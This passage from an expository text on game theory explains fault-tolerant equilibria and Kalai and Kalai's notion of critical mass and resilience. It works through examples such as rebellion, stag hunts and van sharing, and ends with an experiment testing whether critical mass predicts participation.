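Vasal and Berry adapt the usual proof that equilibria exist. For each plan the sound players might have, they find the strategies that are best responses for a player whatever the faulty players do. If each sound player has at least one such strategy for every plan, a t-tolerant equilibrium exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a version of Brouwer's theorem for maps that assign a set of points to each point.

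The condition is very demanding and can fail even when a game has a very fault-tolerant equilibrium. In a popularity game, each of n players chooses one of three actions and gets 1 if no other action is more common among the other players. If everybody chooses the same action, the equilibrium tolerates up to (n − 1)/2 faults, which is 500 among 1,001 players. But if a player's non-faulty opponents are evenly split between two actions, a single faulty player can make either action more popular. The condition fails because no action is best whichever one the faulty player picks.

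For games with two actions, Vasal and Berry argue that the condition holds only if some action is dominant or the faulty players cannot affect the comparison between the actions. If neither action were dominant, each would be the safe choice under some plans. A gradual change from a plan where one is safe to a plan where the other is safe would pass through a plan where both are, and there the faulty players could not affect the comparison. The theorem also applies if the condition holds only for plans near the equilibrium. In a game where players want to match as many others as possible, however, the set of such plans shrinks as t grows, until it contains only the equilibrium itself.

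Vasal and Berry's example of a game without any tolerant equilibrium has a 1-tolerant equilibrium by their own definition. The game has three players and two roads, and each player loses 1 for every other player on the same road. In the 1-tolerant equilibrium, the two sound players take different roads. Vasal and Berry also say that the game's only equilibrium is for everyone to toss a coin, but two players on one road and one on the other is an equilibrium too, because a player on the busier road would meet one other player on either road.

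The example does work under Eliaz's definition, where any of the three players may be faulty. A player can be sure of being on the better road only if the other sound player is certain to be on the other road. Any two players may turn out to be the sound ones, so every pair would have to take different roads, which is impossible with three players and two roads.

Exact tolerance is easier to get when players strictly prefer what they do in equilibrium. If each player would lose at least g by switching to any other action, then by the inequality that gave 2tλ, t faults leave the equilibrium exactly intact as long as 2tλ is at most g. In the computer-choice game with 1,001 players, suppose everybody chooses I. Someone whose favourite is M gets 0.9 from I and would get 0.1 from M, so g is 0.8. With λ = 0.0009, the equilibrium tolerates 444 faults exactly. The bound cannot be improved here, because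 445 faulty players who all choose M make M the better choice for anyone who likes it. When everyone chooses their favourite instead, players prefer their choice by only 0.1, and the equilibrium tolerates 111 faults. The going-out game has no margin of this kind, because in its equilibria the crowd is the size at which going out is worth about as much as staying home.

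## Critical mass: how many players must take part

Fault tolerance is the number of players who can abandon an equilibrium before the others have a reason to follow them. Kalai and Kalai call the number who must keep to it the critical mass. In the computer-choice game with 1,001 players, the equilibrium in which everybody chooses I tolerates 444 faults, so its critical mass is 557. If at least 557 people choose I, it is the best choice for everyone, including those who prefer M. Kalai and Kalai use critical mass to rank equilibria, from dominant strategies, which depend on nobody else, to Nash equilibria that depend on everybody.

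### From dominance to Nash equilibrium

The critical mass of a strategy profile π in an n-player game is the smallest number m such that, whenever at least m players keep to π, each of them is making a best response, whatever the others do. The resilience of π, defined as n minus its critical mass, is the largest number of players who can defect from π without giving anyone else a reason to defect. In Eliaz's terms, it is the largest t for which π is t-fault-tolerant.

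If m players keep to a profile π with critical mass m, the defectors would also do best to return to it, because a defector who returned would be one of m + 1 players keeping to π and so would be making a best response. By the same reasoning, m − 1 loyal players are enough to make π the best choice for everybody else. With an m-th loyal player, π is also the best choice for the loyal players themselves, since each then has m − 1 others keeping to it.

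A profile has critical mass 1 if each player's strategy is best even when nobody else keeps to the profile, so it consists of dominant strategies. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if its critical mass is at most n. Write Cₘ for the set of profiles whose critical mass is m or less. These sets form a nested chain,

C₁ ⊆ C₂ ⊆ … ⊆ Cₙ,

with dominant-strategy equilibria at one end and all Nash equilibria at the other. With two players there is nothing in between, but with 1,001 players there are 999 intermediate levels.

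### Rebellion

Kalai and Kalai's main example has 100,000 citizens who decide at the same time whether to rebel. Acquiescing pays 0. The government jails one rebel, chosen at random, for a day. That rebel gets −1 and all the others get 2. (Critical mass depends only on which choices are best, so payoffs need not lie between 0 and 1.) With r rebels, the expected payoff from rebelling is

(2(r − 1) − 1)/r = 2 − 3/r,

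which is −1 for a lone rebel and 0.5 for each of two.

Total acquiescence and total revolt are both Nash equilibria, and neither consists of dominant strategies. But total revolt has a critical mass of 2, because one other rebel is enough to make rebelling worthwhile. Total acquiescence has a critical mass of 100,000 and a resilience of 0, because a single rebel gives everyone else a reason to rebel. Even a slight doubt that the others will acquiesce can make rebelling worthwhile. If each other player independently rebels with probability 1 in 100,000, the expected payoff from rebelling is about 0.10.

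Now suppose the government arrests up to 100 rebels and jails each for a year, which gives them −365. With at least 100 rebels, the expected payoff is

(2(r − 100) − 365 × 100)/r = 2 − 36,700/r,

which is 0 or more only if r is at least 18,350. That is the new critical mass of total revolt. The resilience of total acquiescence rises from 0 to 18,349. Most of this is due to the length of the sentence, since jailing 100 rebels for only a day would raise the critical mass of revolt to just 150.

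### An equilibrium that depends on one player

In another of Kalai and Kalai's games, one producer chooses between making hard and soft chips, and everybody else chooses which kind to use. The producer prefers hard chips whatever the users do. Each user gets 1 for matching the producer's choice and −1 otherwise.

Everybody choosing hard chips is the only Nash equilibrium, and it passes the usual tests for ruling out implausible equilibria. It is strong in Aumann's sense and perfect in Selten's. It is also stochastically stable, which means that a population that adapts over time and occasionally makes mistakes will play it nearly all the time. Yet if a political crisis forces the producer to switch to soft chips, every user has made the wrong choice, so the critical mass is n and the resilience is 0.

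The standard tests miss this weakness because they cover only deviations that players would want to make and very rare mistakes, and the producer's switch is neither. Adding producers increases the resilience. If there are three, and users want to match the majority, one producer can defect without changing anyone's best choice, so the resilience is 1. With 2k + 1 producers, it is k.

### The stag hunt and players who stay away

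In a stag hunt with n players, a game that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau and David Hume, the critical mass can be any number from 1 to n. Each player either hunts or stays home. A player who stays home gets 0, and a player who hunts gets 1 if at least t players hunt and −1 if fewer do. The equilibrium in which everybody hunts has critical mass t. If t = 1, hunting is dominant, and if t = n, a single player staying home leaves every hunter with −1.

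Staying home is one of the actions here, so each absent player counts as a defector. With 20 players and t = 13, the resilience is 7, so up to 7 people can stay home without giving anyone else a reason to do so. If a model has no action that represents absence, we can't use its critical mass directly to draw conclusions about people who don't turn up.

Resilience is measured against the worst that defectors can do, which is not always to stay away. Suppose each of 1,001 people chooses a language and gets a payoff of 1 for each other person who chooses the same one. If everybody chooses English, the equilibrium has a resilience of 500, because 501 people switching to Spanish would make Spanish the better choice for the rest. If people can also be absent, and an absent person matches nobody, then no number of absences gives the others a reason to abandon English.

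Critical mass also depends on the most reluctant player. Suppose 99 of 100 guests will enjoy a party if at least one other guest comes, but the last guest will enjoy it only if all 100 come. The equilibrium in which everyone attends then has a critical mass of 100, although a single absence would keep only one more person at home. Without the last guest, the critical mass would be 2.

### Why these levels and no others

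The chain would be less interesting if one could define many other sensible concepts between dominance and Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Kalai prove that, given three conditions, there are none. For them, an equilibrium concept is any rule that selects a set of profiles, possibly empty, in each game with n players. Their conditions are:

- *Best-response monotonicity.* Suppose π is an equilibrium, and one player's payoffs change in such a way that this player's part of π is still a best response in every case where it was one before. Then π is still an equilibrium.
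- *The sure-thing principle.* If π is an equilibrium of two games, it is also an equilibrium when chance decides which of the two applies and the players must choose before finding out.
- *Anonymity.* It makes no difference if we rename players or strategies, or add an exact copy of a strategy.

A concept satisfies all three if and only if it is Cₘ for some m from 0 to n + 1, where C₀ accepts no profile and Cₙ₊₁ accepts every profile.

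It is easy to check that each Cₘ satisfies the conditions. The converse uses stag hunts as benchmarks. Take any concept that satisfies the conditions, and let m be the highest critical mass of any profile it accepts. We need to show that it accepts everything in Cₘ. (The cases m = 0 and m = 1 are simpler, so suppose m is at least 2.)

Let π be an accepted profile with critical mass m. Then in some situation where exactly m − 2 of the others keep to π, some player i would gain by leaving it. Change the payoffs so that everybody always gets 0, except that player i gets 1 for leaving π in that one situation. Each player's part of π is still a best response in every situation where it was one before, so by monotonicity the concept still accepts π. By anonymity, it also accepts π in versions of the game where other players are in i's position. The sure-thing principle then implies that it accepts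 π in the average of all these versions, where every player would gain by leaving whenever exactly m − 2 others stay.

Copied strategies extend this temptation to cases with fewer loyal players, because a player who uses an exact copy of their part of π counts as a defector even though nothing in the game has really changed. After another round of averaging, everybody is tempted to leave whenever m − 2 or fewer others stay. In a stag hunt with threshold m, hunters are tempted to stay home in exactly these cases, so everybody hunting must satisfy the concept in that game.

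Now suppose a profile in any game has critical mass m or less. We treat playing one's part in it as hunting and doing anything else as staying home. With stag-hunt payoffs, the concept accepts the profile by anonymity. When we restore the game's own payoffs, each player's part is still a best response whenever m − 1 others keep to theirs. By monotonicity, the concept accepts the profile there too, which completes the proof.

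The equilibrium of the chip game has critical mass n. By the theorem, anyone who accepts this equilibrium and the three conditions must also accept every other Nash equilibrium of every game with n players, including the fragile joint project.

### Testing the conditions

Kalai and Kalai show that some familiar concepts, including approximate equilibrium, violate the conditions. Suppose you choose top or bottom and your opponent, who always gets 0, chooses left or right. Against left, you get 0.95 from top and 1 from bottom. Against right, you get 1 from top and 0 from bottom. Top against left is a 0.1-equilibrium because you could gain only 0.05 by switching. If we lower the 0.95 to 0.85, you could gain 0.15, so top against left is no longer a 0.1-equilibrium. But in both games top is a best response to right and not to left, so monotonicity requires top against left to count as an equilibrium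 in both games or in neither.

Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that the two games have different best responses if the opponent can randomise. But rescaling the payoffs leads to the same conclusion. Doubling every payoff doubles what a player can gain by switching, but it changes no best response, even to mixed strategies.

Critical mass therefore does not measure approximate tolerance. In the going-out game with 1,001 players and h = 0.4, the equilibrium in which exactly 601 people go out has a resilience of 0, although it tolerates at least 50 faults at ε = 0.1. The equilibrium in which everybody joins the fragile project also has a resilience of 0, but there one defector makes each of the others lose everything. Gradwohl and Kalai suggest an approximate version of the index, which counts the defectors needed before somebody could gain more than ε.

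Requiring exact best responses also makes most mixed equilibria look fragile. If everyone in the going-out game goes out with probability 0.6 and one person changes to 0.61, the others strictly prefer to stay home, though only by 0.00001. Kalai and Kalai suggest that mixed equilibria are fragile whenever randomising is meaningful, but the odd-or-even party is an exception. When all the guests toss coins, the equilibrium survives n − 2 faults, so its critical mass is 2.

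Kalai and Kalai give a second example to show a weakness of monotonicity itself. A player can choose a safe payoff of 0 or take a risk that pays off only if the opponent chooses sensibly. In one game, the risk could win a googol (10¹⁰⁰) or lose a tiny amount. In the other, it could win a tiny amount or lose a googol. The best responses to each definite choice by the opponent are the same in both games, so monotonicity treats the risky equilibrium alike in both, although few people would. They point out that Nash equilibrium and dominance share this weakness.

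Selten's perfect equilibrium violates the sure-thing principle. Suppose player 2 is indifferent between left, middle and right, and is expected to choose middle. Player 1's payoffs are as follows.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A: top | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Game A: bottom | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Game B: top | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Game B: bottom | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and B: top | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
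| Coin toss between A and B: bottom | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In game A, top is the better choice if player 2's rare mistakes are more than twice as often left as right, and in game B, top is better if they are more than twice as often right as left. So top with middle is perfect in each game. But when a coin toss chooses between the two games, any mistake makes bottom better, so top with middle is not perfect. Kalai and Kalai object that perfection depends on imagined mistakes that are not part of the game.

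The sure-thing principle also has a drawback. Two friends each get 1 if they eat together. If they walk together, one gets 4 and the other gets 0, and which one gets 4 depends on whether it is sunny or rainy. If they do different things, both get 0. Eating together is a strong Nash equilibrium in either kind of weather, so the principle requires us to accept it even when they don't know the weather. But if both kinds are equally likely, walking gives each an expected payoff of 2, so they would gain by switching together. Kalai and Kalai concede that a reasonable concept might reject eating together, but only by assuming that players make deals, which goes beyond individual best responses.

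Their example of a concept that violates anonymity accepts a profile only if player 1 gets the highest possible payoff. It also violates monotonicity, because player 1's payoff elsewhere could rise without changing any best response. A cleaner example is a concept that requires only player 1 to make a best response. It satisfies the other two conditions, so the theorem would fail without anonymity.

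### Forming an equilibrium and keeping it

Kalai (2020) developed two closely related numbers in *Viable Nash Equilibria*. The defection index of a profile is the smallest number of defectors who can give somebody a reason to abandon it, which equals the profile's resilience plus 1. The formation index is the number of loyal players needed to make the profile dominant for everyone else, which equals its critical mass minus 1. The two indices add up to n.

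He equates the defection index with the level of resilience used by Abraham and colleagues, but their measure concerns coalitions that gain together. The prisoner's dilemma and the bargaining table show that an equilibrium can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

The formation index matters to anyone trying to start something new. Kalai imagines a network with 200 million potential subscribers, where each subscriber gets 1 for every other subscriber and pays 9.99. Once ten people subscribe, joining is the best choice for everyone else. Kalai and Kalai add a case with 12 passengers who can each take a taxi for $100 or share a van that costs $180 in total. Two people sharing the van pay $90 each, so the critical mass for everybody taking the van is 2. If the van company promises one passenger a fare of at most $50, everyone else should join, the fare falls to $15, and the company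 never has to cover any of it. If the van cost $1,000, the critical mass would be 10, and the company would need nine passengers to accept such an offer and trust one another to do so.

Conventions such as a common language are hard to start and hard to stop, because both indices are about half the population. Kalai and Kalai use this to explain why Sweden needed a large government campaign to move its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in 1967. Kalai gives the same explanation for the failure of repeated attempts to introduce the metric system in the United States. These cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and a population may also keep a convention because changing it is expensive.

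Kalai gives the wrong defection index for a well-known experiment, the beauty-contest game. In this game, people choose numbers from 0 to 100, and those closest to two thirds of the average each win a prize. The only Nash equilibrium is for everybody to choose 0, but people in laboratories rarely play it. Kalai attributes this to a defection index of 1. Under the rule he states, however, if only one player defects, 0 is still closest to the target, so those who chose it still win. With three or more players, it takes two defectors to make 0 a losing choice, one choosing a high number and the other a number near the new target. The index is therefore 2, which is still low.

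Both indices also leave out who the defectors are. If everybody in a town wants to match most of their 200 neighbours, universal agreement has a resilience of 100. Its resilience falls to 0 if a newcomer arrives who knows only one resident, although nobody else's situation has changed. Choosing the right people can likewise make an equilibrium easier to form. Kalai's party-line game has three Democrats and five Republicans, who each want to differ from as many members of the other party as possible. If the committed players can't be chosen, it takes six of them to make the party line dominant for the rest. But two committed Democrats are enough to make all five Republicans follow the party line, which then gives the third Democrat a reason to follow it too.

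### Does critical mass predict behaviour?

Kim, Min and Wooders (2024), in *Viable Nash Equilibria*, tested the formation index with a version of the stag hunt. Each person in a group chose whether to take part. Those who took part got €8 if more than t people did so, and nothing otherwise. Those who stayed out got a lottery ticket that paid €8 with a fixed probability. The equilibrium in which everyone took part therefore had a critical mass of t + 1.

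The experiment had 150 subjects in nine online sessions. Each subject played four rounds with different thresholds, without learning the results between rounds, and was paid for one randomly chosen round. The table shows the share who took part, with the number of participants needed for success in brackets.

| Group and chance of €8 for staying out | More than 20% needed | More than 40% needed | More than 60% needed | More than 80% needed |
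|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 50% | 95% (5) | 90% (9) | 72% (13) | 43% (17) |
| 10 people, 50% | 97% (3) | 93% (5) | 70% (7) | 37% (9) |
| 20 people, 75% | 98% (5) | 82% (9) | 50% (13) | 29% (17) |

For each group size and lottery, participation fell as the critical mass rose, as the index predicts. The symmetric mixed equilibrium predicts the opposite, because when the threshold is higher, people must expect more participation to remain indifferent about taking part.

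Across group sizes, participation depended on the share of the group that had to take part. When that share was the same, Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between groups of 10 and 20. Neither critical mass nor resilience alone predicts participation well across group sizes. When nine participants were needed, 90% took part in groups of 20 but only 37% in groups of 10. Resilience was 3 both when 17 of 20 were needed and when 7 of 10 were, but participation was 43% in the first case and 70% in the second. A better lottery also reduced participation at the higher thresholds, although it changes neither critical mass nor resilience.

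The computer screen had "participate" preselected, which may have raised participation throughout. The groups were also small, and the subjects were choosing for the first time, with no established habit. The results therefore bear on how easily an equilibrium forms, but do not test whether an existing one survives defections.

The effect of group size has some support in theory. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) studies a coordination game in which players are unsure how many others there are. In this model, a larger group makes people more willing to take part, and group size helps to select a single equilibrium where the game would otherwise have several.
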